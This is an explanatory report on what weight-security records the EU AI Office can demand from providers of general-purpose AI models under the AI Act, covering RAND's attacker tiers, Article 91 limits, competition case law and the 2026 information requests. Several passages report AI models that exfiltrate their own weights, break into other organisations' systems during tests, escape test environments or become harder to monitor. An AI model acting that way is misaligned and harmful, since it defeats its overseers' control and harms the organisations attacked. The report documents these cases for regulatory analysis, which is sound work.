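# Security evidence the EU AI Office can demand from general-purpose AI model providers

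## Model weights, state attackers and the EU security duty

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to protect the models against theft. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies, which the Act calls providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to formally request information from providers, including the records behind their security claims, such as audit certificates, access logs and reports by outside testers. The rest of this section uses "artifact" for any such document or record. The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can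 reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. They are stored in ordinary computer files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, put the leading models of the time at terabytes each.

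A model's weights hold the result of everything the provider spent to develop it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids these costs and needs only hardware to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND estimated the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

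If an attacker copies the weights even once, the provider loses control over how that copy is used. A provider can ban a customer, filter requests or withdraw a model from sale only because the model runs on machines the provider controls. These measures do not affect a copy on someone else's machines, and the provider cannot recall it. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cites concern models from Meta and Mistral. The provider may not notice a theft, because the original weights stay in place. RAND notes that most intrusions by state-grade attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them.

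The size of the weight files helps the defender a little because large files take longer to steal. Sending one terabyte takes a bit over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection and about three months on a one-megabit-per-second connection. Several proposals for strong protection therefore put a physical cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such caps work and whether a company could operate under them.

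A state probably has stronger reasons to steal model weights than saving the cost of training. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, expect the value of the best models to come increasingly from automating AI research inside the company, and less from selling access. A state could use such a model to build the next one, and states without one have a reason to slow down whoever has it. Stolen weights also reveal some of the methods used to produce them, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. These incentives are large, but they are not evidence that states have stolen weights.

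### The duty in Article 55 and the status of the Code

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

The Act calls the most capable class of models those "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's security chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would owe these duties, but warned that a fixed threshold could soon cover hundreds of models (opening statement, *Safety & Security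 Chapter*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A July 2026 amendment postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), but enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began on schedule.

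The word "adequate" in Article 55(1)(d) is hard to interpret because the article names no attacker, standard or list of measures. The accompanying recital, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 115*, adds that protection should last, "if appropriate", throughout the model's lifecycle and take account of accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. It also gives examples of measures that could help, such as securing the weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, and controlling digital and physical access. It does not specify how strong an attacker the protection has to withstand.

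The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills some of this gap. In its Safety and Security chapter, signatories commit to enough protection to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable over the whole model lifecycle, without the qualifier "if appropriate". They choose and declare which attackers they mean to stop. The commitment ends once the provider securely deletes a model's weights or publishes them for download. It also excludes any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption is sensible, since guarding a model achieves little when a better one is freely available, but it means that a strong open release can immediately remove an older closed model from the Code's security commitment. Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exemption.

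Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed. A provider that doesn't sign still has the full duty and must show compliance some other way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's own measures with the Code's, and warns that such providers may receive more requests for information. The Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. It also promised some patience early on, and gave the security measures as an example of what might take time.

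Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard appears, but it attaches the presumption of conformity only to the harmonised standard. CSET therefore overstated the Code's effect when it wrote that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence as compliance. The Code's own objectives, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Code of Practice Explorer*, include the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office may therefore ask a signatory that has carried out every listed measure why those measures are adequate, and the signatory needs to be able to explain.

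### RAND's tiers of attackers and levels of security

An answer needs a scale of attacker strength. When signatories of the Code describe their protections to the AI Office, they also describe how far these align with international standards or other guidance. The Code gives RAND's 2024 report, which contains such a scale, as an example of this guidance. The report is not law and describes its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, but no other scale has the same standing here.

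RAND sorts attacks into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by what a single operation can draw on. Each tier has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both sets of definitions, which come down to this:

| Attacker tier | Staff and time | Budget | What the attacker starts with | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: likely thwarts amateur attempts |
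| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2: likely thwarts most opportunistic professional attempts |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | SL3: likely thwarts syndicates or insiders |
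| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications | SL4: likely thwarts most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations |

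"State attacker" covers the last two rows, OC4 and OC5, whose budgets differ by a factor of one hundred. A provider's claim of protection "against state actors" is therefore vague unless it names the tier. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 describes the few operations that a state considers most important. The budgets understate what states can do, because a state reuses tools and access it has already paid for.

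SL1 and SL2 are mostly good ordinary practice. SL3 adds serious measures against insiders and requires two independent layers of security, while SL4 requires four and SL5 eight. From SL4, RAND also no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and wants the protection built into purpose-made hardware.

RAND wrote of the top level on its scale, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It said that some of the necessary equipment did not exist yet and that companies would probably need help from the national security community. It also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

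RAND built the scale from a literature review and interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A provider that claims to have reached SL4 is therefore claiming to have put in place measures that a group of experts, after some argument, judged likely to work, but whose effectiveness nobody has measured.

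Work since then has mostly made the top level more concrete. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Its March 2026 draft keeps RAND's description of the OC5 attacker and concentrates on buildings, chips and vetted staff, which a company must start work on years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues put the weights in enclaves, each inside one building, on a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to hold even if every other defence fails. They acknowledge that current AI chips lack some of the protections the design needs, and that the commercial threat models behind those protections leave out physical attacks. They also say it is an open question whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government involvement.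 With the SL5 specification still in draft, a provider that tells the AI Office it has already reached SL5 would need extraordinary evidence.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale from weights to research know-how, which can leak in a conversation, and concluded that the two highest levels might need government help. A third RAND report, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), found that AI available in April 2026 made offensive cyber capability much more widely accessible than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. An earlier RAND study had found no statistically significant benefit from AI help. The tiers are defined by people, weeks and dollars. If an attacker with $1,000 and a few days can now do what used to take a professional, the lowest tier, OC1, covers a stronger attacker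 than it did in 2024, and a test from that year against "amateurs" is no longer good evidence of protection against them.

### Four questions for every artifact

Most artifacts describe a control, meaning a single protective measure. The same four questions apply to all of them:

1. Does the control exist on paper?
2. Does it cover every copy of the weights?
3. Did it work throughout the period in question?
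4. Would it stop an attacker of a stated tier?

A yes on one question can easily be mistaken for a yes on the next. For example, requiring two people to approve any copying of weights is a respectable control. RAND includes approval by several people in its SL3 benchmark, and Thiergart and colleagues require it for critical operations on protected models. If a provider answers a request with a signed policy that contains this rule and names who may approve, the answer to the first question is yes.

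Suppose too that the policy applies to the main storage cluster, but the weights are also on the servers that handle customer requests, in a backup, and on machines lent to an outside testing firm, where one administrator can copy files alone. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate attack route and observes that the weights can be stolen through one even if security is otherwise comprehensive. The answer to the second question is therefore no, but a reader could not tell that from the policy and would need a list of every place where the weights are stored.

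Suppose the provider then extends the rule to all those places. In March the approval software breaks down, and for nine days engineers use an emergency account that needs no second person, because a training run can't be delayed. The written policy doesn't change during this time. A control has what auditors call operating effectiveness if it worked throughout a period, rather than merely existing. Only records from the period can show whether it did, and here they would show that it failed.

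Suppose the provider also has a flawless log for the year, with two different people approving every recorded copy. This is good evidence against a lone disgruntled employee, who belongs in OC3, because the employee would have needed an accomplice. But an OC4 attacker, with a hundred people and a year, could take over both approvers' accounts, or bribe one approver and hack the other. It could also use an unknown flaw in the storage software to read the weights without going through the approval step. RAND no longer trusts safeguards like approval enforced only in software at SL4, so at OC4 the fourth answer is no unless other controls close those routes. The flawless log doesn't change that, because it wouldn't record a theft that bypassed the approval step.

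## What a request for information may ask for

The provider holds most of the records needed to answer these four questions, and the AI Office obtains them through Article 91 of the AI Act. The article's wording allows the Commission to demand any record it needs to assess compliance, and very likely any list or table the provider can compile from its own data. The Commission probably cannot use the article to order a new audit or attack test. The Commission first used Article 91 in August 2026, so the best guidance on its limits comes from older court rulings on competition law.

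### Article 91, paragraph by paragraph

*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documentation that the provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.

The required documentation contains little about security. Article 53 requires providers to document how they built, trained and tested a model, and an annex to the Act lists the minimum contents. For models with systemic risk, the annex adds evaluation results, adversarial testing and system architecture, but not how the provider protects the weights. Article 55 requires providers to document adversarial testing of the model and serious incidents, but its security duty, in Article 55(1)(d), includes no documentation requirement. A provider could therefore submit complete documentation that barely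 mentions theft. Signatories of the Code also write a Model Report that describes their security measures, but the Commission can obtain most security records only as "additional information", and it must be able to show that they are necessary.

Before it sends a request, the AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. This can help both sides, because an official who doesn't know which records a company keeps is likely to ask for the wrong ones. An invitation to a dialogue restarts the time limit for imposing fines, just as a formal request does, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedural rules for evaluations and fines. These rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

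The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can also prompt a request. It has to substantiate its need for the information, and access must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks.

Every request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider or its representative must answer. The provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send. This responsibility matters for security questions because the lawyers who sign the answer rarely know how the storage systems work.

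Article 91 applies only to providers. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission can also question other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement, including the platform's auditors. The AI Act gives it no such power over a provider's auditors, outside testers or cloud company. The Commission therefore probably cannot obtain an auditor's working papers unless the provider has a copy or a contractual right to get one.

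### Existing records, compiled records and new tests

Each kind of artifact includes some material that is probably already in a folder, some that staff would have to compile and some that nobody has produced yet:

| Kind of artifact | Usually exists already | Staff can compile it from existing data | Someone would have to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates and attestation reports | Current certificate, latest full report, exceptions the auditor noted | List of weight stores inside and outside the audit's scope | An audit with a wider scope |
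| Independent security reviews | Final report, terms of engagement, management's response | Current status of each recommendation | A new review |
| Access logs | Raw logs that the provider has not yet deleted | Table of every copy of the weights made in a period, with the account used | Nothing: nobody can recreate events that no system recorded |
| Insider-risk records | Screening policy, training records, case files | Number of investigations and their outcomes, without names | Fresh vetting of staff |
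| Red-team findings | Test reports, repair tickets | List of unrepaired findings and their age | A new test against a stated attacker tier |

Material that a provider must compile for the request will often be the most useful. Suppose a provider's storage systems record every time an account reads a weight file, but nobody has turned these records into a list of copies. An engineer might need a week to write the queries and check the results. The list would be a new document containing information the provider already had, and "any additional information" seems wide enough to cover it. In a case about a competition investigation of cement makers, the EU's General Court accepted that a company may have to put data into a form it does not normally keep. The Court of Justice, the higher court, later struck down one of the requests from that investigation for other reasons and did not decide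 this point.

Ordering a new test is harder to justify, and the better reading of the article is that it doesn't allow this. The article obliges providers to "supply" information, which suggests something they already know or can look up, whereas a penetration test produces new information. Article 92 separately lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Digital Services Act also explicitly requires the largest platforms to pay for regular independent audits, and the AI Act has no similar rule for general-purpose models. The AI Office could still argue that the article's wording is broad and that it can't assess whether protection is "adequate" without a new test.

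This limit only partly protects a provider. The AI Office can ask for every independent review of weight security since a given date. If no reviews exist, "there are none" is a complete and truthful answer, but it is also evidence. A provider with no outside review has to show in some other way that its protection is adequate. If it fails, the AI Office can conduct an evaluation under Article 92 or require measures under Article 93.

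Questions that ask for a judgement are less clear-cut. If a provider has already estimated how long an OC4 attacker would need to reach the weights, that estimate is information it holds. If it has not, the AI Office can ask why it considers its protection adequate, but demanding a new fifty-page study would start to resemble commissioning a review.

### What competition law suggests about the limits

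Under Regulation 1/2003, which governs EU competition investigations, the Commission can request information by "simple request" or by formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but must not mislead the Commission if it replies. It must answer a request made by decision. In both cases the Commission must state much the same things as under Article 91. The rulings below come from competition law and apply to the AI Act only by analogy. An important difference is that the Commission uses competition requests to investigate a suspected infringement, but can use Article 91 to check compliance without suspecting one.

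In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (C-247/14 P, 2016), the Court of Justice annulled a decision requesting information because the Commission had not given clear enough reasons for it. The Commission had sent the cement company a very long questionnaire and explained its purpose in a few general phrases, so the company could not tell what the Commission suspected or why it needed such a range of data. The Court also considered that the investigation was already well advanced, so the Commission could have been more precise.

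By analogy, "to assess compliance with Article 55" would be a weak explanation for a hundred questions about a provider's data centres. A request should at least state the security duty, the models concerned and why each group of records matters. The AI Office would also have to be more exact in a second request than in its first, because it would know more by then.

In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (T-451/20, 2023), the Commission had ordered Meta to hand over all internal documents that matched a set of search terms. Meta objected that these would sweep in masses of irrelevant and private material. The General Court upheld the request. It was enough that the Commission could reasonably suppose the documents would help its investigation, and Meta had to show which search terms went too far. For documents with sensitive personal data, the Commission had set up a virtual data room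 where a small number of people would first check their relevance. Meta appealed, so the judgment's reliability as a precedent depends on the outcome of that appeal.

Under the same approach, a provider that called a request for a year of access logs "disproportionate" would probably lose. It would do better to object to particular items, such as logs from systems that have never held model weights. The data room is a useful precedent for handling insider-risk records, which can contain financial or medical details about named employees.

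The AI Office also has reason to ask for less because its staff is limited. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Reviewing raw logs from a large provider would occupy many of them for a long time, and they would usually learn more from a table of copying events with a sample of the underlying entries.

In an older ruling on self-incrimination, *Orkem v Commission* (374/87, 1989), the Court of Justice held that a company must supply facts and existing documents even if they help to prove an infringement, but that the Commission may not force it to admit one. Under that rule, in the previous section's example of the broken approval software, the AI Office could ask on which nine days the software was down and which accounts copied weights without a second approval. Those are questions of fact, even though the answers might be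 very damaging. The AI Office could not ask the provider to "explain why you failed to provide adequate protection in March", because that would demand an admission.

Legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers out of an investigation, is narrower in EU competition law than many American companies expect. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (C-550/07 P, 2010), the Court of Justice refused to protect emails between a manager and the company's in-house lawyer, because an employed lawyer is not independent enough. An earlier ruling, *AM&S* (1982), limits privilege to communications with lawyers entitled to practise in a member state. American companies often have their lawyers commission the technical report after a security breach, partly to keep it privileged. If the AI Office follows the competition rules, privilege won't cover a report commissioned by in-house counsel,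 or by an outside firm whose lawyers are qualified only in the United States.

### Confidentiality, contracts and foreign secrecy law

A list of every place where a provider keeps its model weights, with unfixed security weaknesses marked, would be valuable to a state attacker, and sending it to the AI Office creates another copy that could be stolen.

The main safeguard is Article 78 of the AI Act, which obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, secure the data it receives and delete them once it no longer needs them. It also limits authorities to requesting data that are "strictly necessary", which sounds tighter than the "necessary" in Article 91. A provider can use this to propose a less dangerous version of a document, such as a red-team report that describes a weakness and its repair but omits the instructions for exploiting it. But the provider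 can't refuse to answer simply because the material is secret, since the confidentiality rules exist so that providers can share secret material with authorities.

Once the European Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine, its implementing regulation allows it to require whoever supplied a document to mark the business secrets in it, justify each claim and provide a redacted version. If the supplier doesn't, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential. If the Commission intends to disclose information despite a claim of secrecy, the supplier has one week to object.

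The company under investigation can see the file only after it receives preliminary findings against it. It then gets the documents that the findings mention, with secrets redacted. Under strict terms, a small number of its outside lawyers and technical experts can read the file's documents without redactions, except for the Commission's internal papers. These advisers could therefore see a rival's security records if those records were in the file. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would do too much harm, and a map showing where model weights are stored could well qualify.

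Third parties also have rights over many of the most informative artifacts. Auditors usually restrict who may read their full reports, and testing firms often insist on confidentiality. A private contract doesn't release a provider from a legal duty to answer, and many such contracts allow disclosure when the law requires it, sometimes after notice to the other party. A provider may therefore prefer a formal request to an informal one, because volunteering the report may breach the contract. Under the implementing regulation, anyone who supplies a document voluntarily also accepts that others may get access to it through the file.

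Secrecy laws outside the EU are a harder obstacle, and Article 91 makes no exception for them. If an American intelligence agency helped a provider test its defences, the report may be classified, and giving it to the Commission without permission could be a crime in the United States. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and Chinese authorities could well apply this to a request from the Commission.

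A provider in this position should say that it is withholding something, name the law involved, describe the type of document and offer a summary it is free to release. This is far better than silently leaving the document out, although the Commission might still find the answer incomplete. A secret review that officials cannot read also gives them little reason to believe that the weights are safe.

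### Deadlines, delivery and fines

The AI Act sets no fixed time for answering. The Commission chooses the deadline and, under the European Commission's implementing regulation, must take account of all the interests involved. It can grant more time if the provider gives reasons before the deadline expires and the delay would not harm the investigation. Asking for three more weeks because one data centre's logs are in a different format therefore has a better chance than a general plea of complexity. The regulation's 21-day minimum applies to replies to preliminary findings, not to answers to requests for information.

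Providers normally send their answers digitally, with a qualified electronic signature, the most secure type of signature in EU law. They can use post or hand delivery only if digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult. The regulation does not provide for officials to read a very sensitive document at the provider's offices instead, so a provider that wants this will have to negotiate. The Commission treats a file as not received if it is unusable or contains malware. This could apply to a red-team report with working attack code attached, although the provider would get a chance to resend it.

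One paragraph of the regulation covers information that providers share in real time or near real time. The Commission decides how and for how long they share it. It is unclear whether the Commission could use Article 91 to demand a continuous feed of access logs, because future log entries don't exist when it makes the request.

A request also extends the time the Commission has to impose a fine. It normally has five years from the end of an infringement. Each request restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, which is longer than most companies keep detailed access logs. If a lapse in protection ended in September 2026, the Commission could fine the provider until September 2031. A request in March 2030 would move the limit to March 2035, and further requests could move it to September 2036 at the latest, not counting time spent in court.

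The maximum fine for failing to comply with an information request is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets no other ceiling, and expressly applies this one to unanswered requests and to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A well-regarded analysis, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), wrongly gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures probably come from Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems.

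Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the mistaken figure would understate its exposure by more than €6 billion. For any provider with a turnover below €500 million, the €15 million figure is higher and can be much more than 3% of turnover.

These are maximum fines, and an honest mistake is unlikely to lead to one near that size. The Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, let it respond to preliminary findings, and weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Still, the Commission can fine a provider for exaggerating its security in an answer, even if its protection turns out to be adequate.

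### The requests of August and October 2026

The first requests, dated 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

The title matches the term in competition law for a request that a company may leave unanswered. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar two-step process, in which the Commission follows an unanswered request with a second one and only then threatens a fine for not answering. But the AI Act doesn't require a second request. Under Article 91 the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any such request. The AI Office may well have chosen to proceed in two steps, but a provider that ignores the first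 letter could already be fined.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know whether providers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models. She said the main issue was how they prevent humans or AI from stealing the model. Her mention of AI means the questions cover a model that copies its own weights out, or helps someone else do so, as well as spies and dishonest employees. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what providers do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release.

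*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen said on 9 October that the security questions also include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. No public account of the requests mentions a particular attacker tier, certificate or log, but a provider that received a request may know more.

The number of companies that had to answer the questions about weight protection is uncertain, but probably well below 30. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv, however, the requests to more than 30 companies were about copyright, and Virkkunen confirmed only that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received the questions on security. Some providers received none because the Commission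 was already in close dialogue with them.

Virkkunen named no companies in August. In an October interview, she said the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to a news agency report carried by Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The report presents these companies as the recipients of the earlier requests.

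Other reports from the autumn describe formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. Both companies had informed the Commission before going public. A report carried by Euronext quoted an official as saying at the time that the Commission might "follow up more formally". Constantin, citing the news outlet Euronews, writes that both companies then handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

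According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, dates the requests about the incidents to October.

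The October questions were most likely a separate batch. They were about particular incidents, only two companies are known to have received them, and they came about six weeks after the first round. Some doubt remains because Virkkunen's public remarks in October mostly described the August topics, and the Commission has not published either set. OpenAI and Anthropic may well have received both sets. The request that Uuk describes in November appears to be the October one, since the subject is the same, but it could be a third.

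By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that it could open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission can make a request under Article 91 before opening such proceedings.

### Unreleased and older models

The incidents have set off a dispute over whether the AI Act applies to a model before customers can buy access to it, which remains unclear. The dispute also affects weight security, because a provider may keep its newest model in-house for months, and during that time its weights are probably the ones a state would most want.

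The case against rests on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they are placed on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Constantin reports that lawyers therefore consider testing outside the Act's scope. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as open.

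On the other side, Virkkunen has called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The people Stanciuc cites say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act gives this view some support. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from the "development" of a model with systemic risk, as well as from its sale and use, and a recital expects them to evaluate such models before first release. These duties would make little sense if the Act covered nothing that happens before release.

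Both readings can be partly right. Once a provider has released a model, the AI Office can reasonably ask how the provider assessed and protected it before release. The exclusion is a much stronger obstacle to requests about a model that the company only ever tests internally. It is weaker where a test used a model that customers could already buy, because Article 2(8) covers only activity before a model reaches the market.

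For weight security, the AI Office often doesn't need to win this argument. If an unreleased model escapes its test environment on a network that also holds a released model's weights, the escape is evidence about how well the released model is protected, whatever the legal status of the test. The AI Office can therefore ask about the escape as information necessary to assess a duty that plainly applies. The same reasoning covers any storage systems, administrators and approval software that the two models share. If the provider keeps the unreleased model on entirely separate systems, the AI Office can't rely on this reasoning, and the legal question has to be answered.

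Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance, and until then the AI Office can hardly fine them for inadequate protection of the weights. It could still ask what steps they are taking, although a provider might reply that there is no compliance to assess yet. Few providers would gain much from that reply, because a company that keeps old and new weights on the same servers has to produce the records of those servers for the newer models anyway.

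## The security records a provider should already hold

The AI Office has the strongest legal basis for requesting records that already exist. It is fairly clear which records signatories of the Code of Practice have. Before a signatory releases a model with systemic risk, it must write down which attackers it intends to stop, what protections it has put in place and why it considers them sufficient. Signatories send most of this to the AI Office without being asked. The list of attackers is the weak point, because the provider writes it and the Code doesn't clearly require the list to include states.

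### The Security Goal

Measure 6.1 of the Code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires every signatory to define a Security Goal that names the attackers its protections are intended to stop. The goal must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors" and take into account at least the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models.

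The Code defines non-state external threats as operations by groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. These groups start with major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. The definition is nearly identical to that of the outside attacker in RAND's OC3 tier, except that RAND gives the budget in dollars.

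The definition of insider threats is much broader and has no limit on resources. It covers senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, models that copy out their own weights, and accidental leaks. It does not exclude insiders who work for a government, so if a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer with access to the weights, that engineer is an insider threat under the Code. Every Security Goal should therefore cover state operations that work through an employee.

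State attackers who break in from outside, however, can enter a Security Goal only as "other expected threat actors", a term the Code does not define. A provider could therefore name only crime syndicates and insiders, put in place everything needed to stop them, and truthfully report that it had met its goal. A modest goal also lowers the protection a provider needs, because the appropriate security measures depend on the goal the provider specifies, as the Dutch organisation ALLAI notes in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

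### Whether the goal must include states

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how to interpret another part of the Code, which deals with responsibility for risk inside a company. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, the purpose, and general principles of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have some practical effect. The same method works for Measure 6.1, although it does not settle the question.

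There is a good case that providers of the most capable models must include states among the threat actors they expect. The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a provider can't stop at syndicates and insiders if it expects anyone else. A company with one of the world's best models can hardly claim that no state would want it, and this becomes less plausible as the models improve. Measure 6.1 links the security goal to model capabilities for this reason. The security commitment aims to keep the risks from theft acceptable, and under the Code's recitals, readers should interpret every measure in light of such objectives. If providers could name no "other expected threat actors" whatever the facts, the phrase would have no effect.

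The main argument for leaving the choice to providers is that Measure 6.1 never mentions states. The drafters specified the non-state attacker down to the budget, using a scale whose next tier describes a state operation, but left that tier out. The instruction to "define a goal" also suggests some freedom, and the recitals call for measures proportionate to the risk. A provider could add that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, since RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. This is a weak reason to exclude OC4, because RAND did not say the same of SL4.

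*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares what companies were already doing with the Code's third draft, which set RAND's SL3 as the minimum and mentioned SL4 and SL5 as higher goals. The final version sets no level. A provider can argue that the drafters deliberately removed any obligation concerning states. The AI Office can reply that some of that obligation remains in the phrase "other expected threat actors".

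A provider can easily follow the Code closely and still not require protection against state attackers. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the Code. The framework includes a risk tier for models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own, at no more than the cost of human experts. It requires security level SL3 for these models. METR warns that the measures in its example may not be sufficient and says it is not recommending them.

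A Security Goal for a leading model is probably deficient if it doesn't address state attackers. The provider doesn't have to guarantee that every state operation will fail, because the goal describes whom the protections are intended to stop, and the test is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't say which tier of state attacker a provider must plan for, and a provider could reasonably include OC4 and leave out OC5.

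The wording also gives providers a reason not to record which attackers they expect, because if a provider writes that it expects OC4 attacks, it must include those attackers in its goal and protect against them. The AI Office should therefore ask separately which state attackers the provider expects, what evidence supports that expectation, and why its goal includes or excludes them.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) makes a related criticism of the AI Office's position. It argues that the Office enforces the rules using definitions that providers partly set themselves, and that companies do not have to disclose these definitions as decisions they made. The paper's examples are about safety testing, but the first point also applies well to the Security Goal. The second point is too strong for the security duties of signatories,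 who must report the goal and be able to show their key decisions on request.

### The minimum protections in Appendix 4

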